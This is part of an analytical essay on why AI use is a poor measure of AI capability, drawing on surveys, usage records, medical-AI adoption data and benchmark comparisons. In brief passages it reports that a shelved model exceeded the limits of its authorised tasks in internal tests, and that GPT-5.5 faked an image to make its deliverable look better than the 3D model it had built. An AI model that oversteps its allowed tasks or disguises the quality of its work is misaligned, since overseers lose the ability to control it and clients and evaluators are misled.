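People also seem to find it hard to consider capability separately from use. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It asks some respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

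A machine that can do every task can do every job made up of those tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The researchers put it decades later. These are the years by which their combined forecasts give a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
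| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10% of those invited replied, leaving 1,580 usable responses, and that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. It adds that the survey team doesn't know why the two forecast dates are so far apart, though differences in definition and wording may contribute.

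Respondents may think about adoption despite the instruction. The word "occupation", unlike "task", brings to mind licences, employers and unions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, makes this mistake when it describes the occupation question as requiring economic deployment, although the definition concerns only what people could build.

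Respondents may also picture a short, well-defined piece of work when they read "task" and all the messy work of a job when they read "occupation". If so, the later date for occupations would reflect a real judgement about capability. It would also be the better guide to consequential acts, since renewing prescriptions in a busy clinic is more like a job than a short, well-defined task.

The years also depend partly on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst then has to fit a curve to each respondent's answers and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). A shift of a few years between surveys may therefore mean little.

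### Raters who know the work

Even people rating their own jobs give very different answers. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of Anthropic's staff think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. Only 5% of American workers think the same about their own jobs. Both groups could be right, because their jobs differ. But Anthropic's staff also know the models better than most people and have more reason to believe in them, and the survey can't separate these influences.

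Judging finished work is easier than imagining what a system could do. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O*NET. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the researchers expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most such tasks by 2030. They counted work of "minimally sufficient quality" as a success, so even at 97%, 30 of every 1,000 results would fall below that standard.

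In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) had 410 employees rate how important certain cognitive capabilities, such as memory, are for their work, and estimated the same capabilities in six AI systems from benchmark results. This has clear advantages over asking workers to judge the technology, because they know their own jobs better than they know AI, and a job's demands change more slowly than the models do. But the resulting score is relative and doesn't test whether a system reaches the level a task requires. It could help a clinic decide which tasks to pilot, but it couldn't show that the system was safe.

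### Risk and autonomy in Anthropic's records

Records of use describe what people did with AI. In the study that estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, Anthropic also had Claude score each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that there would be no consequences if the action went wrong, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Agents scored low for autonomy if they seemed to be following explicit instructions and high if they seemed to be operating independently. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each level, so it treats the scores as comparative, not absolute.

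Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency averaged 2.2 and 7.7. One of the riskiest groups, at 6.0 and 8.0, involved hiding code in software to steal access keys. Anthropic can't tell simulated actions from real ones, but it suspects that many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

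The 0.8% figure is a share of individual actions, so agents that take many small steps dominate it. Suppose ten coding agents each edit files 200 times, and four payment agents each take four steps, the last of which sends money abroad. Only 4 of the 2,016 actions (0.2%) are irreversible, but 4 of the 14 agents (29%) have performed one. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample over-represents agents with many steps. Anthropic also leaves out groups of actions that only a few customers perform, and a new medical or legal use would probably start out in such a group.

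Despite these gaps, Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Much of its evidence comes from Claude Code, its coding agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches that the agent worked without stopping (the top 0.1%) grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no jumps when new models came out. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive make similar arguments. All three companies sell the products they say people underuse.

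The smooth growth is decent evidence that users' trust and ambition affect how long agents run, but weaker evidence of unused ability. The longest stretches got somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic compares a figure of about 42 minutes with METR's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while Anthropic's is the time the model ran. A user who stops an agent early may know that it often fails at long tasks.

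The claim may apply even less to medicine or law. A programmer can test an agent's code by running it, but Anthropic points out that checking an agent's output in those fields may take considerable effort. A doctor has little reason to give an agent work that she would have to redo to check.

### Observed and delegated exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) used records of Claude's use to give each occupation a score they call observed exposure. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) compares this score with a widely used rating, made with GPT-4, which estimates how much of an occupation's work a language model with suitable software could speed up by at least half. The average occupation scores 0.51 on that rating but only 0.08 on observed exposure. The median observed exposure is 0.00, so at least half of occupations show practically no use.

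Subtracting observed use from the rated potential leaves 43 points that appear unused, but Anthropic's records of Claude miss uses of other AI systems, such as a nurse asking ChatGPT a question. In the survey that Dominski and colleagues used, all 143 occupations with enough respondents had AI users, and the lowest share was 5%. Many occupations with an observed exposure of zero therefore probably include people who use AI. The rating also measures whether AI can speed up work, often with a person still doing part of it, which is much easier than performing a consequential act alone.

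Records of conversations also can't show whether someone tried AI once or now relies on it. Lee and colleagues looked for evidence of reliance in skill files, which are documents that tell an AI agent how to do a particular job. Developers share many of these publicly on the code-hosting site GitHub. They converted about 888,000 skill descriptions and about 18,000 O*NET tasks into vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. An occupation's delegation index is the average similarity between its tasks and all the skill files, weighted by each task's importance.

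This index has a rank correlation of 0.56 with a rating of AI's technical capability, 0.47 with the speed-up rating and only 0.26 with observed exposure. Lee and colleagues suggest that people build an agent only where the technology works reliably, because building one takes effort, whereas trying a chatbot takes almost none. If that is right, delegation to agents is a better sign of capability than ordinary use.

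The index and the capability rating could agree because both depend on how O*NET words its tasks, in which case their agreement would reveal little about what AI can do. The index compares that wording with other text, and the rating comes from Google's Gemini reading it. Industrial production managers score 0.171 on the index, almost as high as software developers at 0.175, but they seem unlikely to have handed nearly as much of their work to AI. Their task descriptions may just resemble the planning and process management common in skill files.

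Public files are also a poor record of consequential acts. A doctor has little reason to publish an agent that sorts patients' records, and a criminal would want to hide one that attacks networks.

Lee and colleagues also found that the index rises with pay in occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but falls with pay in those that require a master's or more. They propose that highly educated work may be hard to specify in advance, or that professionals may be free to decide how fast to automate it, but they can't yet tell which. Physical work could also explain some of the pattern, since oral surgeons have the lowest score of any occupation, and podiatrists, dermatologists and dentists are all in the bottom 20. The researchers adjust for the speed-up rating, which should remove part of this effect but perhaps not all.

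### What non-use is evidence of

The more likely people would be to use an AI system that could do an act, the more strongly their not using it suggests that it can't. Suppose an analyst sees a 50% chance that a system can renew prescriptions to the required standard. If it can't, there is a 95% chance that a given clinic leaves it unused. If it can, and nothing else discourages its use, the chance that the clinic leaves it unused might be only 20%. Learning that the clinic doesn't use the system then raises the probability that it is incapable from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or 83%. But if legal restrictions would lead 90% of clinics to leave even a capable system unused, the probability rises only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51%. A randomised trial can correct for non-use, but ordinary records can't because they have no comparison group.

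Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that slow uptake in safety-critical work reflects real limits. A system can do well in tests and still be too unpredictable, or too hard to check, for a hospital to depend on. One of their examples is a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed about two thirds of cases in a hospital. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then a warning was of little use.

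They are right that tests can miss serious faults, as also happened with the kidney-scan model whose performance fell to the level of chance in a silent trial. But researchers found the sepsis tool's faults by measuring its performance. A lack of users would not have revealed those faults, because a tool that works can also lack users.

Part of the disagreement is about what capability means. If it means scoring well on a test, unreliability is a separate barrier to use. But if it means performing the act well in a real clinic, an unreliable system lacks the capability, and clinics that avoid it are responding to what a tester would want to measure.

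Even a reliable system might go unused for other reasons, such as liability. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) cites legal research finding that the law tends to favour doctors who follow standard care over those who follow an AI's recommendation, so a doctor may be legally safer ignoring the AI's advice even when it is good. Habit is another possible reason, though it is harder to measure. Claude Code's longest runs grew steadily between model releases, as one would expect if people were gradually getting used to leaving the agent alone.

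Lost income is another possible reason for opposing a use of AI. In 2020, radiology's professional bodies told the US Food and Drug Administration that they supported AI that assists radiologists but opposed AI that reads scans without a radiologist's confirmation. They argued that performance could be uncertain or vary between sites. But where radiologists are paid per report, AI that replaces the report also takes away the fee. Either motive could explain their opposition, so the opposition doesn't show which is at work.

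### How better AI can meet more resistance

Fooken and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how lost income could turn support for AI into opposition as it improves. A provider's gain from each case that switches to AI is:

gain = savings from AI's help − (profit per review × reviews lost to AI)

At first AI only helps, for example by taking measurements on an X-ray, which saves the radiologist time on a report she still bills for. Replacing the whole report requires more capable AI. This table scales the paper's numerical example so that each review earns a profit of $50 and AI's help can eventually save $25 per case. Capability increases down the table.

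| Reports AI can help with | Reports AI can replace | Savings per case | Review profit lost per case | Provider's gain per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2% | $3.97 | $1.14 | $2.83 |
| 50% | 16% | $12.50 | $7.93 | $4.57 |
| 84% | 50% | $21.03 | $25.00 | −$3.97 |
| 98% | 84% | $24.43 | $42.07 | −$17.64 |

Once the gain turns negative, providers oppose adoption. A policymaker who gives their interests some weight then approves AI for fewer cases than would be best for patients. The adoption gap in the paper's title is the benefit patients would get from extending AI to one more case. Once providers oppose adoption, this gap widens with every improvement in the technology. Use may still rise, but by less than the improvement justifies. In the paper's example, use rises, falls and then recovers, although capability increases throughout. An analyst who measured capability by use would wrongly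 conclude that the AI got worse when use fell.

The model also predicts too much use when AI is weaker, because providers gain from using it, so heavy use doesn't prove that AI is capable either. Mammography may be a parallel. Software that marks suspicious areas on breast scans spread in the United States after Medicare, the public insurer for older people, began paying for it in 2001, but large studies found that it didn't make diagnosis more accurate.

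Fooken and colleagues don't claim that income explains any particular decision, but their model suggests a way to test whether it does. Danish public hospitals pay doctors a salary, so a radiologist there doesn't lose a fee when AI reports a normal chest X-ray. If Danish hospitals adopted a system but American practices that are paid per report refused it, lost income would be a plausible explanation, provided that differences in liability and patients couldn't account for the contrast. If neither adopted it, lost income would be a less plausible explanation, and the doctors would be more likely to have found something wrong with the system.

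## Delays between a capability and its release, approval and use

An AI system may also go unused because it is new. A hospital that hasn't adopted a system six months after its launch may be waiting for next year's budget, but that wouldn't explain a delay of ten years. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs separate dates for when a capability was first credibly demonstrated, when it was released, when it was legally authorised, when it was paid for or integrated into existing work, and when it came into common use.

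Some of these dates depend on definitions. A credible demonstration needs stated conditions and a reference standard, so most launch videos don't qualify. Common use needs a threshold, such as half of all eligible cases, which the analyst should choose before looking at the data. The order of the steps can also vary, and some may not apply. GPT-4 was already on sale when Goh and colleagues tested its diagnostic reasoning, and a criminal who attacks a network doesn't need a regulator's approval or an insurer's payment.

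### Autonomous eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, often without early symptoms, so American guidelines recommend an eye examination every year. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, analyses photographs of the retina in an ordinary clinic and decides whether the patient should see a specialist, without a doctor reading the images first. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in any medical specialty.

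| Milestone | Date | Work behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate results on past photographs | 2016 | Researchers collect graded images and train a network |
| End of IDx-DR's pivotal trial | 2017 | The developer tests the system on patients |
| FDA authorisation | April 2018 | The regulator reviews the trial |
| Support in the American Diabetes Association's care standards | 2020 | Specialists review the evidence |
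| Billing code | January 2021 | A committee defines the service so that insurers can pay for it |
| Common use | Not reached by 2023 | Clinics buy cameras and change their routines |

*A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* gives the dates from 2017 to 2020, and Sylvia (2024), *AI imaging helps enhance early diabetic retinopathy detection and improve patient outcomes*, gives the date of the billing code. A waiver like Utah's could have shortened the wait for authorisation, but it would not have affected the billing code.

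The starting date is debatable. *Analysis and Comparison of Two Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Algorithms* describes another program, Retinalyze, which dates from the mid-2000s or earlier and looked for individual signs of damage. The 2016 result in the table also belongs to a different system. According to *Artificial intelligence powers digital medicine*, that system's developers trained a network on 128,175 photographs and tested it on two sets that ophthalmologists had graded, where its AUC was 0.97 to 0.99. The best starting date for the consequential act, screening a patient with no specialist present, seems to be 2017. The wait for authorisation is then about one year, but it would be more than ten if counted from Retinalyze.

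In the pivotal trial of 900 patients, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. If 200 of 1,000 patients had the disease, it would miss about 26 of them and unnecessarily refer about 74 of the others. The FDA authorized the system on the basis of these results in April 2018, so a ban can't explain low use after that.

### What the insurance claims show

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, searched American insurance claims from 2018 to 2023 for codes that cover AI software. Use grew from 335 services in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, but only 8,272 of nearly 16 million eligible adults received any in those six years. Three quarters of the 14,133 services were a heart-scan analysis, and the other 3,558 included eye screening and every other kind of AI software in the study. Even if all 3,558 were eye exams on different patients,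 and only 5% of the insured adults had diabetes, fewer than one in 200 people with diabetes would have had an AI eye exam in that time.

Insurance claims undercount use because a clinic that screens patients at its own expense files no claim. The billing code for AI eye screening did not exist before 2021, so a chart of claims would show the screening starting that year, although clinics could legally have used it since 2018. The study covers only commercially insured adults, so it leaves out most older Americans.

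Health records also suggest very low use. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in the US*, Shah, Sokol and colleagues (2024) searched the records of 62 healthcare organisations, which included nearly five million people with diabetes, for the same billing code. AI handled 0.09% of eye exams, according to the news report *Doctors rarely use AI assisted screening to detect diabetic retinopathy*. Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy* adds that under 5% of the patients had eye imaging of any kind. These figures are easy to mix up. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, apparently describing the same study, gives "fewer than 5%" as the share of patients whom AI screened, which is compatible with 0.09% but suggests a rate about fifty times higher. The news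 report also dates FDA approval to 2021, perhaps by confusing it with the billing code, which would make the delay seem almost three years shorter.

IDx-DR's manufacturer reports that over 1,000 clinics have the system. This figure measures availability better than use, since a clinic can own the software and rarely use it.

### Why clinics might wait

Payment probably explains part of the delay. *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech* calls financing the gatekeeper to clinical adoption and counts only 16 billing codes for AI-based procedures. Having a code doesn't guarantee an attractive price. *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine* says payment often depends on the physician's work, the practice's expenses and liability insurance. That formula is poorly suited to an exam designed to need almost no work from a physician.

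Liability is a weaker explanation for the low use of IDx-DR than for that of most medical AI, because the manufacturer accepts liability by contract. Doubts about performance outside the trial may matter more. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* warns that regulatory clearance doesn't necessarily make a system ready for real clinics. Low use could therefore still partly reflect limited capability, but these records don't show how much is due to that and how much to the price of a camera.

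Buyers may also wait because they expect something better. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can install AI now, run a pilot, or wait a year. Suppose today's system is worth $10,000 a year to a clinic and costs $12,000 to install, and that an installed system captures only a quarter of later improvements. Leaving out the pilot, the clinic's gains over two years would be:

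| Value of next year's system | Install now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $10,500 | $8,000 |
| $30,000 | $13,000 | $18,000 |

Faster progress makes AI more valuable in both columns, but it also makes waiting the better choice. Tewari, who works for a venture capital firm, offers a theory but no data on what firms do. The theory seems more relevant to language models, which improve every few months, than to a camera system that does one job.

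### Delays that haven't ended

An average delay calculated only from AI systems already in use will usually be too short, because it leaves out those still waiting. Suppose researchers demonstrated ten medical tools in January 2020, and by January 2026 four had come into common use, after 2, 3, 4 and 5 years. The average delay for those four is 3.5 years. The other six have already waited six years each, so even if they all came into use the next day, the average for all ten would be (14 + 36) / 10 = 5 years.

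Statisticians call those six cases right-censored, meaning that the analyst knows each delay is longer than six years but not when it will end. One way to include them is to divide the number of deployments by all the years that the tools have spent waiting:

deployment rate = 4 ÷ (14 + 36) = 0.08 per year

If that rate stayed constant, the average delay would be 1 / 0.08 = 12.5 years. That is a strong assumption, since some tools may never come into use. Even without it, the median delay must be longer than six years, because fewer than half of the tools were in use by then.

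When the tools were demonstrated in different years, the analyst can use the Kaplan–Meier method. For each length of delay, the analyst takes the tools that had waited at least that long and calculates the share still unused afterwards, then multiplies these shares together. In the example, this gives 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7, so 60% were still waiting after five years. A tool demonstrated in 2024 would count for its first two years and then drop out of the calculation, so the analyst would not have to guess whether or when it will be used.

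Leaving out unfinished cases can also make recent delays look shorter than earlier ones, even if nothing has sped up. A tool demonstrated in January 2024 can appear in a January 2026 list of deployed tools only if it was deployed within two years, whereas one demonstrated in January 2016 could have taken up to ten.

To correct for this, an analyst should start from a list of demonstrations, such as registered trials, and follow every one. If a developer abandons a tool, the analyst should record that as a separate outcome, because the tool is less likely to be deployed than those still waiting. Eye screening is itself a selected example, well documented largely because the FDA authorised it.

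### The three-to-five-year estimate for health care

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that medical AI systems with human-level diagnostic accuracy in research often need three to five more years for approval, integration and training before they are widespread. Its only source for this sentence is Goldfarb and Teodoridis's 2022 Brookings article *Why Is AI Adoption in Health Care Lagging?*, which can't have measured how long recent language models take to reach clinics. The sentence also doesn't specify which systems it covers, how common a system must be to count as widespread, or what happened to systems that never became widespread.

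Eye screening doesn't fit the estimate of three to five years well. It got a billing code just over four years after the 2016 results and was still rare in 2023, more than six years after those results. One slow case can't refute a claim about what "often" happens, but the estimate looks more like a rough judgement than a measured average.

The same passage reports that AI coding assistants became widespread within one to four years of their release. The medical figure is measured from when the AI proved accurate in research, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how much more slowly medicine adopts AI.

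### Models that the public can't use

Developers delay releasing the most capable language models partly for safety reasons. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack. Public records of use would have shown nobody using the model, but that would not have been evidence about its skill.

One model can also have several release dates. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but planned to limit its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The September date would therefore be wrong for those functions.

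OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within the limits of its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). That was a problem of propensity, so the decision doesn't suggest that the model lacked ability. Hong's workplace tests have since included a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. If it can do what GPT-6.1 could, the capability may reach users even though GPT-6.1 doesn't, which is a good reason to date capabilities separately from products.

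A restriction by one developer may only delay public access to a capability, because the open-weight models that AISI tested were only months behind closed ones in cyber skills. Developers of open-weight models can't withdraw downloaded copies.

Outside evaluators who test a model before release can establish that a capability exists before the public can check. They also have less reason than the developer to exaggerate it, and they can test with safeguards off. Their result gives the latest possible date for the capability's arrival, since the model may have had it for weeks before the test. An earlier model's failure on the same test can narrow the range, if the testers made a serious effort to elicit the capability from both models. But evaluators see only the models that developers show them. A model kept inside the company leaves no outside record, so the capability will seem to have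 arrived later than it did.

### Academic tests of outdated models

Academic papers can also make a capability seem to arrive late, because many of them test models well behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched a database for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. An AI model read the titles and abstracts and picked out 18,574 that evaluated language models. For each paper, the researchers measured the gap, in points on Epoch AI's index of general capability, between the strongest model tested and the strongest available at the time of the test.

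The median gap across the 12,668 papers that could be scored was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points with each year of publication. In the first quarter of 2026, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was still the model that was most often the strongest in a paper.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, and most papers don't give a date. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that undated tests happened 180 days before publication. If a test really happened a year before, the best model at the time was weaker, and the audit overstates the gap. These are the medians under different assumptions:

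| Papers and assumed test date | Median gap in index points |
|---|---|
| Undated tests on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Undated tests 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
| Undated tests 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 scored papers that state a date | 3.52 |

The last figure doesn't rely on guessed dates, so it is the most trustworthy for those papers. It may not represent the rest, because researchers who record the date may also choose models more carefully, and medical papers are much more likely to give a date than coding papers. The evidence that papers lag is therefore strong, but a typical lag of 10 points is much less certain. The 14.84 figure may be the most relevant to readers, since it roughly compares the tested models with the best ones available when the paper came out.

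Journal delays explain only part of this. In 4,014 papers, a stronger model from the same family was already available at the assumed date of the test and had come out within 90 days of the tested model's release. Most of these papers used GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was available. Cost or limited access may explain the choice, but the audit didn't cover the reasons.

The lag misleads readers most when a paper presents its result as a finding about AI in general, as about 52% of the abstracts did. An old model's success at a task is good evidence that current systems can do it, but its failure is weak evidence that they can't. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any tests with newer models, so nobody knows how many of the failures would become successes. They also found no clear sign that the models in papers with negative conclusions were further behind than those in papers with positive ones.

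This lag can also make later delays look shorter than they were. Suppose a model could renew prescriptions to the required standard in January 2025, but academics kept testing older models and first reported a success in January 2026. If the law then changed in January 2027, the wait for permission would appear to be one year in the published record, although it was actually two years.

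## The same systems measured by different methods

Studies of different models can disagree because one model is better, so methods are easier to compare when they measure the same system, or systems from the same date. Software has the most comparisons of this kind. Writing code is usually less consequential than prescribing or driving, but the software studies show how far apart two measurements of one model can be.

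### Passing the tests and passing review

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the code), and an automated grader tests it. In a real project, a maintainer also has to accept the patch before merging it into the main code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell them which patches came from a model.

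The maintainers' acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate. Roughly half the patches that passed the tests would not have gone into the main code.

METR adjusted both figures for inconsistency among maintainers. It also gave the maintainers 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. With only 47 patches, the true human rate could be between about 54% and 80%, which would give that model an adjusted score of about 43% to 63%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Without the adjustment, the gap is about 35 points.

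The model, the problem and the patch were the same under both methods, so the gap must come from how each method judged success. Some patches broke other code or didn't solve the problem. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. For a consequential act, a tester would want to count these two kinds of fault separately, because a prescription renewal with the right dose and an untidy note in the record is a much smaller problem than one with the wrong dose.

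The maintainers' verdict measures what the models can do in one attempt with no feedback. A human programmer usually gets comments from the maintainer and tries again, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults in style, so METR doesn't conclude that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches.

The choice of judge also changes the time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the automated tests half the time on problems that take a person about 50 minutes, but maintainers judged its solutions acceptable half the time on problems that take about 8 minutes. Both figures are imprecise because most SWE-bench problems take a person a similar amount of time.

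### Developers who were slower with AI

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR measured how access to such models affected programmers' own work. They recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects. The developers listed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each on average, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

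The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted cuts of almost 40%. People can therefore be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which is a reason to distrust surveys that rely on their estimates.

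The 19% slowdown is the effect of allowing developers to use AI, which they could decline to do. Screen recordings showed no AI use in about 16% of the tasks where AI was allowed, and some use in 3 of 54 recordings where it wasn't. Dividing the 19% by the difference in the share of tasks with AI use gives a slowdown of roughly 24% for the tasks on which developers used AI because they were allowed to.

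This result seems to conflict with the benchmark scores of the time, when the best models could solve around half of SWE-bench Verified unaided. Most of the conflict disappears when the same standard of success is applied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was about 6 minutes when judged by METR's maintainers and 31 minutes when measured by the automated tests, and the developers' tasks were much longer than either. The developers' projects also had strict standards for new code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they kept.

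The developers were also unusually hard to help, because they knew their projects well and much of what they knew wasn't written down where a model could read it. Becker and colleagues found evidence that this familiarity, the size of the projects and the developers' excessive optimism about AI all contributed to the slowdown. They warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time.

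### When developers won't work without AI

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% (with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and the new developers' time by 4% (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR believes that AI probably sped these developers up by early 2026, but considers the trial only very weak evidence of how much.

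The main problem was that developers had come to rely on AI. Some declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One told METR they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more people unwilling to take part.

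An invented example shows how large the bias could be. A developer has 100 hours of work. AI would shorten 70 hours of it by 5% and the other 30 hours by 80%, an overall saving of 27.5%. If the developer submits only the tasks that AI barely helps with, the trial will find a saving of 5%. Random assignment can't fix this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

Recorded times were unreliable too. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so it was unclear how much time to count. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

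A trial of prescription renewals could avoid part of this problem by randomising every request as it arrives, since clinicians don't choose which patients run out of tablets. It could still lose clinicians who refuse to work without the tool. Trials are therefore easiest to run early, before people depend on AI, but that is also when the systems are weakest.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

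The widest gap comes from two benchmarks that both compare a model's finished work with a professional's. GDPval is the blind comparison by Patwardhan and colleagues, in which experts devised the tasks. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, used projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for paying clients. Several OpenAI models have scores on both:

| Model | GDPval: matched or beat the expert | Remote Labor Index: as good as the freelancer |
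|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.25% |

The GPT-5.5 figure for GDPval, from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, seems to be the most recent that OpenAI has published. The Remote Labor Index scores come from *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the leaderboard of Scale Labs, which runs the human evaluations. GPT-5.2 ran at a higher reasoning setting for GDPval than for the Remote Labor Index. By October 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led the leaderboard with 21.25%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 20.83%. Those scores correspond to 51 and 50 successes on 240 projects. Scale Labs gives no confidence interval, but for 51 successes it would run from about 16% to 27%.

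Mazeika and colleagues started with the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork. They dropped categories that involved physical labour, took a long time to evaluate or were hard to judge on a screen. They also excluded projects that required talking to a client or working in a team. Of the 550 projects that freelancers supplied, 240 passed the checks. These include animations, architectural drawings and 3D models. They took freelancers a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5.

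The two benchmarks define success in much the same way. Three evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's, and a project succeeds if most of them think the model's work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. These evaluators know which work is the reference, while GDPval's graders see both pieces unlabelled. The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds, because two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

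Differences in the tasks probably account for most of the gap. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, which suits language models, whereas the freelance projects lean towards images, sound and video. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) also points to the longer hours that the freelance projects take. Later results make length a less likely explanation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models' success rates don't fall as projects get longer, and may rise slightly. Models can finish some work in minutes that takes a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

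Part of the early gap came from the set-up. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work. The rise from 2.5% at launch to over 20% a year later therefore reflects both better models and better elicitation. The changes to the set-up can't explain the whole rise, since Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after many of them had been made.

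Neither benchmark measures how often a second professional would succeed. The freelancer's work sets the standard, so it passes by definition, but another competent freelancer might produce work that the evaluators like less. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had previously merged. Without a similar check, we can't tell from a score of 21% how far the best model is from an ordinary freelancer.

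The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, setting its threshold so that the pass rate for earlier models matched the human figure of about 3%. The judge passed far too many projects from newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its crude 3D model couldn't have produced, and an evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so an automated score can be useful for comparing systems even when it greatly overstates how often they succeed.

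### Five causes of disagreement

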